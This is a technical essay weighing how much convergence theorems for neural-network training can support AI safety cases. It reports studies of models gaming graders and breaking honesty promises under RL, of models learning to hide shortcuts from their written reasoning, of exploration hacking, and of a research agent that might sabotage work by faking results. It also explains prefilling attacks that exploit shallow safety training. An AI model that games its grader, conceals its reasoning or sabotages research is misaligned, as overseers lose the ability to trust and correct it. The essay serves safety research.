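A preference for simplicity is a reason for some optimism, since the intended behaviour may be the simplest one that fits the data. A model that answers truthfully everywhere, for example, needs no list of exceptions. But an unintended solution can be simpler still, as when a program with the expected outputs copied into it is much shorter than one that solves the problem. The gridworld result concerns complexity and regret, so it doesn't show that simple policies are the ones developers want. The formula describes Bayesian learning, which SGD resembles only loosely.

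The starting model also matters, and in reinforcement learning a small initial difference in probability can decide the outcome. Suppose a model can give three responses to a task: the intended solution with probability 2%, an exploit with 1%, and a useless response with 97%. The first two earn full reward and the third earns nothing. Policy-gradient training raises each response's logit in proportion to its current probability times its advantage over the average reward, so the intended solution's logit at first rises twice as fast as the exploit's. By the time the average reward reaches 99%, the intended solution has a probability of about 97% and the exploit about 2%. If their starting probabilities were swapped, the exploit would end up at about 97%. A guarantee of enough exploration would not help, because the model already samples both responses and both earn full reward.

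*Toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, illustrates similar "rich-get-richer" dynamics. Geodesic focuses on the state of a model just before heavy reinforcement learning. These dynamics can help a developer if pre-training and earlier fine-tuning have already made the intended behaviour more likely than the unintended one. A developer who wants to rely on this needs evidence about the starting model, which a convergence theorem does not provide.

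### Safety training that stops at the first few words

Sometimes the objective has essentially one best solution and that solution is not what the developers meant. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method of safety training, typically minimises expected harm plus a penalty for moving away from the base model:

w × E[Harm] + KL(P ‖ P_base)

Here P is the model's distribution over replies, Harm is a score between 0 and 1, and w sets how much harm counts. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, proves that this objective concentrates safety training on the opening of a reply. Let hₜ be the average harm of a reply given its first t tokens. Position t's contribution to the harm gradient is the average covariance between hₜ and the gradient of the log-probability of token t. If the first k tokens determine how harmful the reply will be, later tokens don't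 change hₜ. The covariance at those later positions is then zero, so they receive no training signal from the harm term.

The exact minimum shows the same thing. If the model can represent any distribution, the objective is lowest when

P(reply) ∝ P_base(reply) × e^(−w Harm(reply))

When the first k tokens determine Harm, this formula changes only the probabilities of those tokens. Given the same opening, the rest of the reply has exactly the distribution it had in the base model. Suppose the base model refuses a dangerous request 10% of the time and w is 10. At the minimum, the odds of refusal are about 22,000 times higher, and the model refuses 99.96% of the time. But in a prefilling attack, where the attacker writes the first words of a compliant reply, the trained model continues just as the base model would. Young cites earlier measurements of this pattern in real models, whose differences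 from their base models fade after the first few tokens.

Young concludes that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment "regardless of optimization quality". In its strict form, this conclusion requires that the opening of a reply completely determines its harm. Suppose the base model, once it has begun to comply, breaks off and refuses 1% of the time, and the harm score treats such a reply as harmless. The model that exactly minimises the loss then breaks off 99.6% of the time, so perfect optimisation would produce deep alignment.

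In practice, training would probably stop short of the minimum. In this example, a model that learns only to refuse at the start gets 98.7% of the possible reduction in loss. It begins to comply only about once in 2,200 replies, so it gets almost no training in breaking off once it has begun. The PL ratio at that point, taken with respect to the logits of the two choices, is about 10⁻⁸. The loss curve would look flat while the model still had no defence against prefilling. Large singular values can reveal a failed LoRA run, but this model has a small update and a low loss.

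Young's remedy is to change the objective. It adds a penalty, over a set of harmful openings, for failing to produce a token such as "Sorry" that starts a recovery. Beyond the point where harm is fixed, the best response multiplies the odds of recovery at position t by

e^(v γ^(t−1))

where v is the weight of the penalty and γ, at most 1, discounts later positions. If the base model recovers 0.1% of the time and v is 10, recovery rises to about 96% without discounting. With γ = 0.9 it is still only 0.16% at position 30, so the discount largely decides how deep the protection goes. Young presents this as a hypothetical defence, and notes that breaking off in the middle can be worse than finishing a reply and adding context. The analysis also treats Harm as known. Developers have to estimate it with a reward model, which may have blind spots of its own.

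### Models that work for the grader

An imperfect grader can make an unintended model the global optimum. Suppose a coding model trains on many tasks, and in 1% of them the tests contain a mistake, so that correct programs fail and only programs that reproduce the mistake pass. A model that always writes correct programs gets an average reward of 0.99. A model that works out which program will pass the tests, and writes that program, gets 1. A stronger guarantee of convergence to the global optimum therefore gives the developer more certainty of getting the second model.

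A penalty on what a model writes can fail in a related way. If developers penalise a model whenever it writes in its reasoning that it is taking a shortcut, the model can reduce the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less. The training objective does not distinguish between the two. A run that ends with no mention of shortcuts has minimised the penalty, even if the model takes as many as before and its written reasoning has become a poorer guide to its actions.

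A model may also come to pursue the grader's approval in general. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking and define it as the degree to which a model's beliefs about what its grader rewards guide its behaviour. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and an intended one act alike and get the same reward. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues change what the model believes about the grader:

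1. A language model writes several thousand articles, memos and other documents set in a world where the grader rewards one thing and the developer's leadership, or its users, prefer the opposite.
2. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the tested model on these documents.
3. They fine-tune a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed.
4. They give both copies the same tasks and compare their behaviour.

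The documents have to describe the grader and another authority as wanting different things. In early experiments, the documents described only one authority, and models inferred that the others must want the same thing, so a change in behaviour could have been an attempt to please users. The researchers checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified whom the model had been trained to please each time.

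They then applied it to checkpoints from the reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, which in this version had no safety training. In one task, the model can finish its work only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

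The effect of the belief grew from 0.75 to 4.2 in log-odds. The late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it had seen any documents, so only the belief that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced the rate well below its original level, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general. The tendency to side with the grader also rose over the run across 14 coding evaluations, mostly about neutral matters such as quotation mark style, though the size of the rise varied.

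On evaluations designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%, so reading the model's reasoning would have missed some of this behaviour.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji made a first attempt to repeat the finding on another model, applying the method to Olmo 3, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. The project was small and covered only one model, but the o3 result also comes from a single run. The evidence therefore shows that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but not how often it does.

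Theorists have started to ask which kinds of training favour reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. Training reinforces a task-specific habit only on that kind of task, but it reinforces attention to the grader on every kind. If the same number of training steps covers 100 kinds of task instead of 10, each task-specific habit gets a tenth of the reinforcement, while attention to the grader gets as much as before. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety likewise lets reward-seeking dominate even when it is very unlikely at the start.

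The standard remedy for an unintended minimum is to add training examples where the shortcut and the intended behaviour disagree. In the program-judging model, one unsound program that passes the tests, with a target of 0, adds ½w₂² to the loss and makes (1, 0) the only minimum. No such example exists for a model that correctly predicts its grader, because the reward is the grader's verdict. Developers can improve the grader so that it agrees with their intentions more often, which removes the advantage of reward-seeking on the training tasks. A reward-seeking model and the intended model would then do equally well on those tasks, but they could still behave differently wherever no grader is present.

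### Changes outside the fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour on unrelated ones. In the best-known case, emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Later work by Betley's group found that a model trained to use archaic names for birds may answer other questions as if it were living in the 19th century. The training loss doesn't measure these changes, because the questions that reveal them are not in the training data.

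Recent measurements show that the size of the effect depends heavily on the model. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets. They sent each resulting model 520 harmful requests and had another language model score the replies from 1 (harmless) to 5. Some of the averages were:

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3 1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3 1.7B, full | Llama 3.2 3B, LoRA | Llama 3.2 3B, full |
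|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 school mathematics problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.94 | 3.78 | 4.71 | 3.82 |
| Openly harmful examples | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

Fine-tuning on risky financial advice did nearly as much damage as fine-tuning on openly harmful examples. Fine-tuning on a hundred mathematics problems made Qwen3 much more harmful but did not make Llama with LoRA more harmful.

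Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, prove a lower bound on side effects of this kind. Let r be the total distance by which fine-tuning has to move the model's outputs on the fine-tuning examples, and let σ be the largest factor by which a small change in the weights can move those outputs. The weights then have to move by at least r/σ. If they don't move far, gradient descent keeps them close to the directions given by the gradients of the fine-tuning examples. Let γ be the smallest factor by which a movement in any of those directions changes the outputs on some other population of inputs. The typical change on that population is then at least

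γr/σ

for a linear model, and at least a constant fraction of this for a network that meets the theorem's conditions.

Suppose a model is fine-tuned on a single example, and another input's output gradient has the same length as the example's, with a cosine of 0.3 between the two gradients. Fine-tuning that moves the example's output by 1 then moves the other input's output by 0.3. If both gradients have length 1,000, the weights move by only 0.001, but the other output still moves by 0.3. Keeping the weights close to their starting values therefore does not by itself prevent unintended changes to other outputs.

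The first step of the proof is a convergence theorem, which shows that the error on the fine-tuning examples falls exponentially. The smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel, which also gave the PL constant for wide networks, sets the rate. So the same proof shows that fine-tuning will succeed and that, when the overlap γ is positive and the edit is small enough, it will have side effects.

The bound shares the weaknesses of those convergence theorems. It covers squared loss, requires a positive smallest eigenvalue, and assumes that the gradients of the outputs change slowly near the starting weights. It applies only to small edits, and one of its limits on r tightens with the cube of the kernel's conditioning. If the largest singular value of the matrix of output gradients is ten times the smallest, the permitted edit is a thousand times smaller than it would be if both equalled the smallest.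 Since γ describes the worst direction, the bound also weakens as the fine-tuning set grows. Finally, the bound measures change whether or not it is harmful. Developers benefit from the same kind of spillover when a single example of refusal restores a damaged model's safety, as in the repair experiments of the previous section.

Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on linear regression, two-layer networks and a small model with one attention layer. They changed the labels of a few examples from one population and measured the effect on another. Spillover grew with the overlap between the populations, and a penalty on weight changes reduced movement but didn't prevent spillover when the overlap was large. Populations further from the fine-tuning examples could also change more. This is less surprising given that they moved the population away by increasing its variance up to 80-fold. That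 makes inputs about nine times as long, and in a linear model longer inputs magnify the effect of any weight change. Awasthi and colleagues say that confirming the explanation for real language models needs a more detailed study.

### Is the damage inevitable?

Springer and colleagues argue that loss of safety under fine-tuning is "structurally inevitable" when three conditions hold. Safety must depend on a small number of sensitive directions in the weights, the fine-tuning gradient must start out nearly perpendicular to those directions, and the curvature of the fine-tuning loss must then bend the training path towards them.

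Fine-tuning can damage a model's safety even when its first step does not, as an example with two weights, x and y, shows. Let the safety loss be 50y², so that y is the sensitive direction, and let the fine-tuning loss be −x + kxy. From (0, 0), the first step changes only x. But as x grows, the slope in the direction of y grows with it, so later steps change y too. Under gradient flow, x is about t after time t and y is about −½kt², so the safety loss is about 12.5k²t⁴. With k = 0.1, it is 0.008 at time 0.5, 0.125 at time 1 and 2 at time 2. Springer and colleagues prove the same fourth-power growth in general. It would explain why a model's safety seems to hold for a while and then fails quickly, and why a defence that checks only the initial direction of training can fail.

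In the example, y never moves if k is zero. In the general theorem, the third condition requires the corresponding quantity to be above a positive number, so the theorem assumes the bending it is meant to explain. Springer and colleagues do not measure this quantity in a language model and say that doing so would take a prohibitive amount of compute. The proof also applies only during part of training. If the initial gradient is only nearly perpendicular, the guaranteed drift is positive only after a while, and the approximation fails if training goes on too long. The paper doesn't show that real runs fall between these limits.

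The theorem also assumes that the original model already matches the ideal distribution for every safety skill. No change to the weights could then improve safety, so the theorem could never predict an improvement. Springer and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is idealised and say that weaker local conditions are enough.

The paper's experiments support some parts of the account better than others. The paper reports that a few directions dominate the sensitivity matrix, but its estimate uses 100 replies in a space of 4,096 dimensions. If each reply contributes one gradient, at most 100 eigenvalues can be above zero for any model. The paper's overlap score measures how far a finished update extends into the sensitive directions. For full fine-tuning, the score separated most of the dangerous datasets from the benign ones, but for LoRA it did not clearly track harmfulness. In both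 cases, it tests whether movement in those directions correlates with harm, not whether curvature caused the movement. The paper states that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful, but its table has two exceptions. The Llama models fine-tuned with LoRA on dialogue summaries and on mathematics both scored 1.10, compared with 1.11 before fine-tuning.

In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kwak, Alssum and colleagues (2025) challenge the idea that fine-tuning inevitably makes a model less safe. They fine-tuned Llama models on ordinary instruction datasets and found that poor optimisation choices caused much of the damage. A better learning rate, batch size and number of gradient steps reduced unsafe replies from 16% to about 5% without reducing performance on the intended tasks. They also propose keeping a running average of the weights during training, which preserved more of the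 original model's safety and needed no extra safety data.

This is good news for developers, because these settings are easy to change. It also fits the bad global minima result, where the optimiser's path affected what the network learned. In convergence theorems, the learning rate and batch size usually matter for speed and stability, but in these experiments they affected how safe the finished model was. The 16% and 5% figures come from keyword matching, which usually looks for stock refusal phrases. It can count a reply as safe if the reply opens with an apology and then complies, so the true rates may be higher.

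## How much weight to give a convergence theorem in a safety argument

A convergence theorem adds little to a safety argument when the training log already shows how close the loss is to its minimum. It is more useful when the log can't show this, for example because the run hasn't happened yet.

### What the training log leaves out

Suppose a company fine-tunes the same model for each new customer, and the first 20 runs all reached a low loss. If the runs are alike and independent, the failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. A theorem that guaranteed convergence with 99% probability for every dataset of a given kind would limit the next run's risk much more tightly, as long as that run met the theorem's conditions.

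A theorem can also bound the distance to a best value that nobody knows. Rearranging the PL condition gives

L(θ) − L* ≤ ‖∇L(θ)‖² / (2μ)

and L* does not appear on the right. With a gradient of length 0.05 and μ = 0.1, the loss is within 0.0125 of its minimum. With μ = 0.0001 the bound is 12.5, which is useless. The catch is that measuring the PL ratio on a run requires L*, so here μ has to come from somewhere else, such as a proof for that family of networks.

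Continued training raises a question about the future that no log of past training can settle. Let H be the most harm that one decision can do, k the number of decisions between updates, T the total number of decisions and ε′ the error rate that training has reached. For a system that keeps training while in use, Buhl and colleagues suggest a bound on total harm of order

Hk√T + Hε′T

If H = 1, k = 100, ε′ = 0.001 and there are a million decisions, then, ignoring constants, the first term is 100,000 and the second is 1,000, so nearly all of the permitted harm comes from the delay between updates. Updating after every decision would reduce the first term to 1,000. Standard results in online learning give the √T for convex losses, but a neural network's loss is not convex.

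### When convergence is evidence and when it is not

Let E be the observation that training has minimised the loss. Bayes' rule gives the odds between an intended and a degenerate solution:

P(intended | E) / P(degenerate | E) = [P(intended) / P(degenerate)] × [P(E | intended) / P(E | degenerate)]

The last factor is the likelihood ratio. If both solutions minimise the loss, it is 1, and the odds stay where they were.

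The developer's confidence in the intended solution can still rise. Suppose that before the run the developer gives 60% to the intended solution, 15% to a degenerate one and 25% to a run that gets stuck at a higher loss. Once the log shows a minimised loss, the developer can rule out a stuck run, and the other two probabilities rise to 80% and 20%. The odds of the intended solution against the degenerate one stay at 4 to 1. But the probability of a degenerate model has risen by a third, and if a stuck run would have produced a useless but harmless model, the risk of harm has also risen.

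Measuring the loss helps to distinguish the intended solution from the degenerate one when their losses differ. Suppose the intended solution has a loss of 0.10 and the degenerate one has a loss of 0.12, and the developer measures the loss with a standard error of 0.01. A measurement of 0.10 then favours the intended solution by a factor of e², or about 7.4. This assumes that training has finished, since a model on its way to the intended solution also passes through a loss of 0.12. A proven bound on the remaining gap would help, because a model whose loss is within 0.005 of the minimum cannot be at a solution that is 0.02 worse.

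Reaching the global optimum can also be evidence against the intended model. In the earlier coding example, 1% of the tests contain a mistake. Suppose a model passes all 1,000 tasks, including the ten with mistaken tests. If a correct program agrees with a mistaken test by luck one time in ten, the intended model would have a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of passing them all, so this result is nearly conclusive evidence that training produced the wrong model. Developers can test for this by planting a few tasks whose tests no correct program could pass.

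### The assumption that training satisfies its objective

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, give a name to a belief that many arguments about trained models rely on. The Objective Satisfaction Assumption is that the trained model minimises its objective over all possible functions and over every situation it will meet, including those outside the training data. They divide the shortfall into three parts:

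- Optimisation error comes from stopping before the training minimum.
- Estimation error comes from training on a finite sample.
- Approximation error comes from the limits of what the network can represent.

A convergence theorem addresses only optimisation error.

Optimisation error, as Maier and colleagues define it, can be negative, although they state that none of the three errors can be. They measure it on the whole population of situations, where a model stopped early can do better than the one that exactly minimises the training loss. Suppose a dataset has noisy labels, and the lowest possible population loss is 0.25 for any function and 0.30 for this network. The model that exactly minimises the training loss gets 0.45, and a model stopped early gets 0.35. The approximation error is then 0.05, the estimation error is 0.15 and the optimisation error is −0.10. Driving the optimisation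 error to zero, as a convergence theorem guarantees, would raise the early-stopped model's loss from 0.35 to 0.45.

Strictly speaking, the assumption fails if a model makes any avoidable error, so its failure alone is no reason for alarm. A safety case can tolerate a small shortfall with a known bound. The objective is only a proxy for what developers want, which is a more serious problem. Maier and colleagues draw on recent mathematical work on Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it. In that work, the outcome depends largely on whether the true goal or the proxy's error has the heavier tail, meaning more extreme values.

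For example, suppose each candidate model has a true value drawn from a standard normal distribution, and its score equals that value, except that one model in 10,000 gets 10 extra points by mistake. A model that scores 3 almost certainly has a true value of 3, while one that scores 10 almost certainly got the extra points and has a true value near zero. Above a score of about 5.9, a mistake becomes the more likely explanation, so selecting for higher scores gives the developer better models only up to about that point and ordinary ones beyond it.

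Nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation of a general-purpose model will become harmful, so Maier and colleagues argue for limiting how hard developers optimise. They call the harmful regime a plausible default, but their reasoning supports only the weaker claim that developers can't rule it out. The underlying theorems cover particular families of distributions, and training does not work by drawing models at random and keeping the best scorer. Still, if a theorem guarantees stronger optimisation of a doubtful objective, that can be a reason for less confidence in the result.

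### A safety case that needs convergence

The debate sketch from the UK AI Security Institute uses convergence as one of its main supports. It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a report, after which the company resets the datacentre. Buhl and colleagues argue for four claims:

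1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate does not rise past a set limit during deployment, because training continues.
4. The agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate.

An average error rate is not enough to support the last claim. Suppose a session involves 1,000 actions, 0.1% of all actions are bad, and sabotage requires ten bad actions in one session. If errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in a session is about one in nine million. If every tenth session instead has ten bad actions and the rest have none, the average is the same but the chance is 10%. Resetting the datacentre makes it harder for the agent to coordinate across sessions, but does not prevent errors from clustering within one.

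During deployment, every answer and action remains subject to debate, and the company regularly retrains the agent on the results. A separate "checker" version of the model also debates the final report several times, and the company uses the report only if it passes every time.

A convergence theorem might help with the first claim. Buhl and colleagues offer only weak evidence that training can find the equilibrium in reasonable time. Efficient algorithms exist for a simplified version of the game, in which each strategy has its own entry in a table, but a language model has no such table. Buhl and colleagues also require an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the model is not missing substantial reward by leaving good strategies untried. They propose several ways to get one, such as estimating the achievable reward from the best of many answers by a trusted model, or freezing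 one debater and training its opponent further to see whether the frozen debater's reward falls. They call the lack of a reliable method "a major gap".

In the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025) explained that proofs of efficient convergence exist for convex losses, but current models are usually outside that setting. Pfau described the field as "pretty far" from results that would rule out exploration failures.

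### Why the PL condition does not guarantee exploration

Supervised fine-tuning uses a fixed dataset, and every example contributes to the gradient whatever the model currently does. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own responses as data, so a response the model never gives contributes nothing, however high its reward would be.

Theorists have proved results close to the PL condition for this setting, but with constants that depend on exploration. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that a small gradient implies a nearly optimal policy, but only if the states the policy visits adequately cover those that some optimal policy visits. The bound contains a mismatch coefficient, which compares how often the two policies reach each state. If an optimal policy spends 10% of its time in a state that the current policy reaches once in a million steps, the coefficient is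 at least 100,000. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) notes that the coefficient is finite only if the sampling distribution includes every state that the target distribution includes. Otherwise the bound is infinite, and a zero gradient is compatible with any shortfall in reward.

The usual remedy in theory is to start training from a wide range of states. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) says that its results "crucially depend" on this. If every state is equally likely as a starting point, the coefficient is at most the number of states, which is a useful bound for a small maze. For a language model, a state is a prompt and the reply so far. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 5 × 10⁵¹⁰ texts of 100 tokens, so the bound is too large to be useful.

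Finite sampling can also keep training from finding a rare strategy. A run of 10,000 steps with 16 responses each produces 160,000 responses, so a strategy with a one-in-a-million probability per response has about a 15% chance of appearing even once. If it never appears, the reward curve flattens just as it would at the true optimum. A flat curve is therefore about equally likely whether training converged to the optimum or never tried the strategy. The PL ratio can't distinguish these cases either, because the developer doesn't know the maximum reward and would have to use the best observed reward instead.

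A high-reward response can have low probability by accident of the starting model, or because of how the model behaves during training. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) points out that a model in this kind of training generates its own data, so it could influence the outcome by changing what it explores. A theorem that assumes adequate coverage can't rule this out. The evidence has to come from outside the run, for example from another model or a person who finds a response with a higher reward. Such a response would disprove the claim of convergence. If a search finds none, the strength of that evidence depends on how thorough the search was.

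### Progress on debate since the sketch

The sketch relied on a debate protocol that had not yet been published. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) have since described the protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* and proved that, under stated assumptions, its equilibria are mostly honest.

The protocol addresses obfuscated arguments, in which a debater hides a flaw that neither side can find. Suppose one model, Alice, claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Alice splits the smaller numbers into intervals and claims that none contains a factor. Both debaters can learn from a quick test that the number is not prime, so one of these claims must be false, but identifying it would require factoring the number. Under older rules, the opposing model, Bob, loses for failing to identify the false claim.

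In the new protocol, Bob only gives the probability that each subclaim is true. Alice then picks a probability that looks wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that subclaim. A human judges the last round. If the false claim is in one of ten intervals and neither debater can tell which, Bob can give each a 10% chance of being false, and Alice can't gain an advantage from the error.

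The main assumption is stability, meaning that small errors in the subclaims do not often change the overall answer. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the overall answer may change with probability at most sε, where s is the stability constant. For a majority vote among studies, two thirds of which support a drug, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate s = 4. Alice must also be able to answer the subclaims. The theorem then states that Alice is right with probability above 1 − 5ε at every approximate equilibrium, provided the debaters are within

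ε / sᵈ⁺¹

of an exact one, where d is the depth of the debate. Both assumptions may fail on at most the same fraction of questions.

A convergence theorem would have to show that training comes within these tolerances of equilibrium. With ε = 0.01, s = 4 and d = 3, a guarantee of 95% accuracy requires a tolerance of 0.01/256, or about 0.00004, on payoffs that range from −1 to 1. The inverse square of this tolerance is about 655 million, and the theorem's bound on Bob's size grows with it. Bob could therefore need vastly more computation than Alice, though a much smaller Bob may be enough in practice.

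Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers can tell from Alice's average payoff whether training has succeeded. In the same example, an honest Alice earns at least 1/256. Against a strong enough Bob, an Alice who is right 95% of the time earns at most 0.95/256 plus a small allowance. Ignoring the allowance, the difference is about 0.0002. If single debates vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, reducing the standard error to that size takes about 260,000 debates. A weak Bob also lets a dishonest Alice earn a high payoff. Training Bob further against a frozen Alice would test for this, but Bob might still not try some good strategies.

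An earlier preprint of the paper contained an error in the main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. Three of its authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed it, and the July 2026 version has the corrected proof. A safety case should therefore allow some probability that a proof it cites contains a mistake.

The theorem describes the equilibrium and assumes that training reaches it. The closest result on reaching an equilibrium is in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025), which lists AI debate among its motivating examples. The paper proves that if both players are two-layer networks of sufficient width, a two-sided PL condition holds with high probability. Under this condition, each player's loss satisfies a PL inequality while the other player is held fixed.

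Natural algorithms can fail to converge even under a two-sided PL condition. In the game 0.05x² + 100xy − 0.05y², one player changes x to lower the value and the other changes y to raise it. Each player's PL constant is 0.1 and the smoothness constant is about 100, as in the running example from earlier sections. With these constants, gradient descent on a single loss would converge with a step size of 0.01. But in this game, if both players step at the same time, the distance to the equilibrium grows by about 41% per step. If they take turns, it shrinks by about 0.1% per step in the long run. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis therefore analyse alternating steps.

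The guarantee is far from covering a debate between language models. It assumes fixed datasets, random Gaussian starting weights and a special form of loss. The required width grows with the cube of the number of examples, divided by the input dimension. For 10,000 examples and 1,000 dimensions, that is a billion neurons before any other factors. The number of steps grows with the cube of the ratio of the smoothness constant to the strong-convexity constant of the underlying game. If that ratio is 1,000, the factor is a billion, compared with 1,000 in the ordinary PL theorem.

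Some of the people behind the debate sketch do not expect such a proof for real networks. Researchers from the institute and the research group Timaeus founded Resolution, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory. They write that guarantees of convergence to safe behaviour exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and that they don't aim to prove any for neural networks. They hope instead to prove guarantees that rest on assumptions about training, and to make practice match those assumptions as closely as possible. They also warn that debate is useless if practical training can't reach its safe equilibria. In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist and an author of both the sketch and the protocol paper, said that nobody can yet prove, even in a toy setting, that methods like debate work for superintelligent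 models. He also said that obfuscated arguments still lack a good solution. The protocol's assumptions about stability and answerable subclaims may explain why he says this despite the published theorem.

### Models that keep changing

Continued training protects against new situations, but the model in use a week later is not the one the developer tested. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove that no number of tests of a model's outputs can certify how it will behave after an update.

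The two-weight network shows why. It computes the same function with weights (1, 1) as with weights (10, 0.1), so testing outputs cannot distinguish them. But after one training step of size 0.1 on an example with input 1 and target 1.1, the output for that input rises from 1 to 1.02 with the first weights and to 2.00 with the second.

Bakman and colleagues use the same freedom in larger networks. They multiply one weight matrix by an invertible matrix and the next by its inverse, which leaves every output unchanged but alters the gradients. By choosing the invertible matrix, they can make a single gradient step on harmless data produce any forbidden output. With h hidden neurons, one step can produce up to h − 1 such outputs at once.

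Bakman and colleagues also trained language models, including the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, that passed standard tests of safety, privacy and honesty. After one gradient step on ordinary instruction data, the models answered harmful requests, revealed information they were supposed to have forgotten and gave false answers. The researchers made these models fragile deliberately and do not claim that normal training often produces them. If two models have identical outputs, any output test has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so it cannot change a developer's odds on which model they have. Those odds have to come from knowledge of how the model was trained or from its weights.

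Access to the weights helps a good deal, because we can then use the inequalities behind convergence proofs to bound how much one update changes a given output. A small step changes the output by at most about the length of the output's gradient times the distance moved in weight space. In the two-weight example, that length is 1.4 at (1, 1) and 10 at (10, 0.1). Bounding the change for every input that matters is harder, so it is more practical to repeat the safety tests after each update.

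Some researchers use convergence theory to make harmful fine-tuning slow. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) raise the curvature of a released model's loss without changing its outputs, much as changing two weights from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) does when the output depends only on their product. High curvature forces small steps, which slows ordinary fine-tuning. But they prove that an attacker with enough knowledge can restore fast training with an overhead that grows only linearly with the size of the model. A convergence theorem gives an upper bound on the number of steps, so it can't show that training must be slow. A defence of this kind would need a lower bound that holds for every method an attacker could use.

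### Assigning weight to each link

Each of the five links from theorem to safety claim needs its own evidence. In the table, the source is where support for a link could come from, and a defeater is a finding that would undermine the link.

| Link | Source | Test | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions hold | A proof for this type of network, or measured constants | PL ratio and smoothness along the run, over several seeds, with bounds on L* | The ratio collapses on another seed, or depends on using the final loss as L* |
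| Algorithm matches | The theorem's statement beside the training code | A short run with the theorem's exact algorithm, for comparison | Clipping, AdamW or model-generated data that the proof does not cover |
| Loss is minimised | The training log, or a bound on the gap | Restarts, and a search for responses with higher reward | Anyone finds a clearly better solution |
| Minimum is intended | An analysis of the objective, such as the debate theorem | Tasks on which the intended and degenerate solutions act differently | Runs with equal loss behave differently |
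| Behaviour carries over | Evidence from deployment-like settings, and continued training | Stress tests, repeated after each update | A new kind of input, or errors that cluster |

Buhl and colleagues recommend stating the claims of a real safety case as probabilities. Suppose a developer claims that a coding agent fine-tuned by reinforcement learning will not tamper with the tests in its users' projects. The developer gives a 30% chance that the theorem's conditions hold. If they do, there is a 50% chance that the training algorithm is close enough to the one in the theorem. If it is, there is a 99% chance that the reward is at its maximum, with the other 1% covering a faulty proof or too short a run. The developer also gives an 80% chance that this maximum is the intended one and a 90% chance that the behaviour carries over to users' projects. The product of these probabilities is about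 11%.

That is the probability that the whole argument works, and the agent could be safe even if it doesn't. Suppose the log shows an average reward so close to its known maximum that the developer is already 95% sure training has finished. A finished agent is safe with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. Let the figure for an unfinished one be 60%. The overall probability is then

0.95 × 0.72 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 71.4%

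Even a theorem that made convergence certain would raise the probability that the model is safe to only 72%. In general, the gain from a theorem is the increase in the probability of convergence multiplied by the difference in the probability of safety between converged and unconverged models. If unconverged models are safer, the gain is negative.

A behavioural test gives more assurance in this case. Suppose the intended agent passes a set of tempting tasks with probability 95%, while a degenerate agent passes with probability 40% because it may recognise the test. A pass multiplies the 4 to 1 odds in favour of the intended solution by about 2.4, which raises its probability from 80% to 90%. The probability that a finished agent is safe then rises from 72% to 81%.

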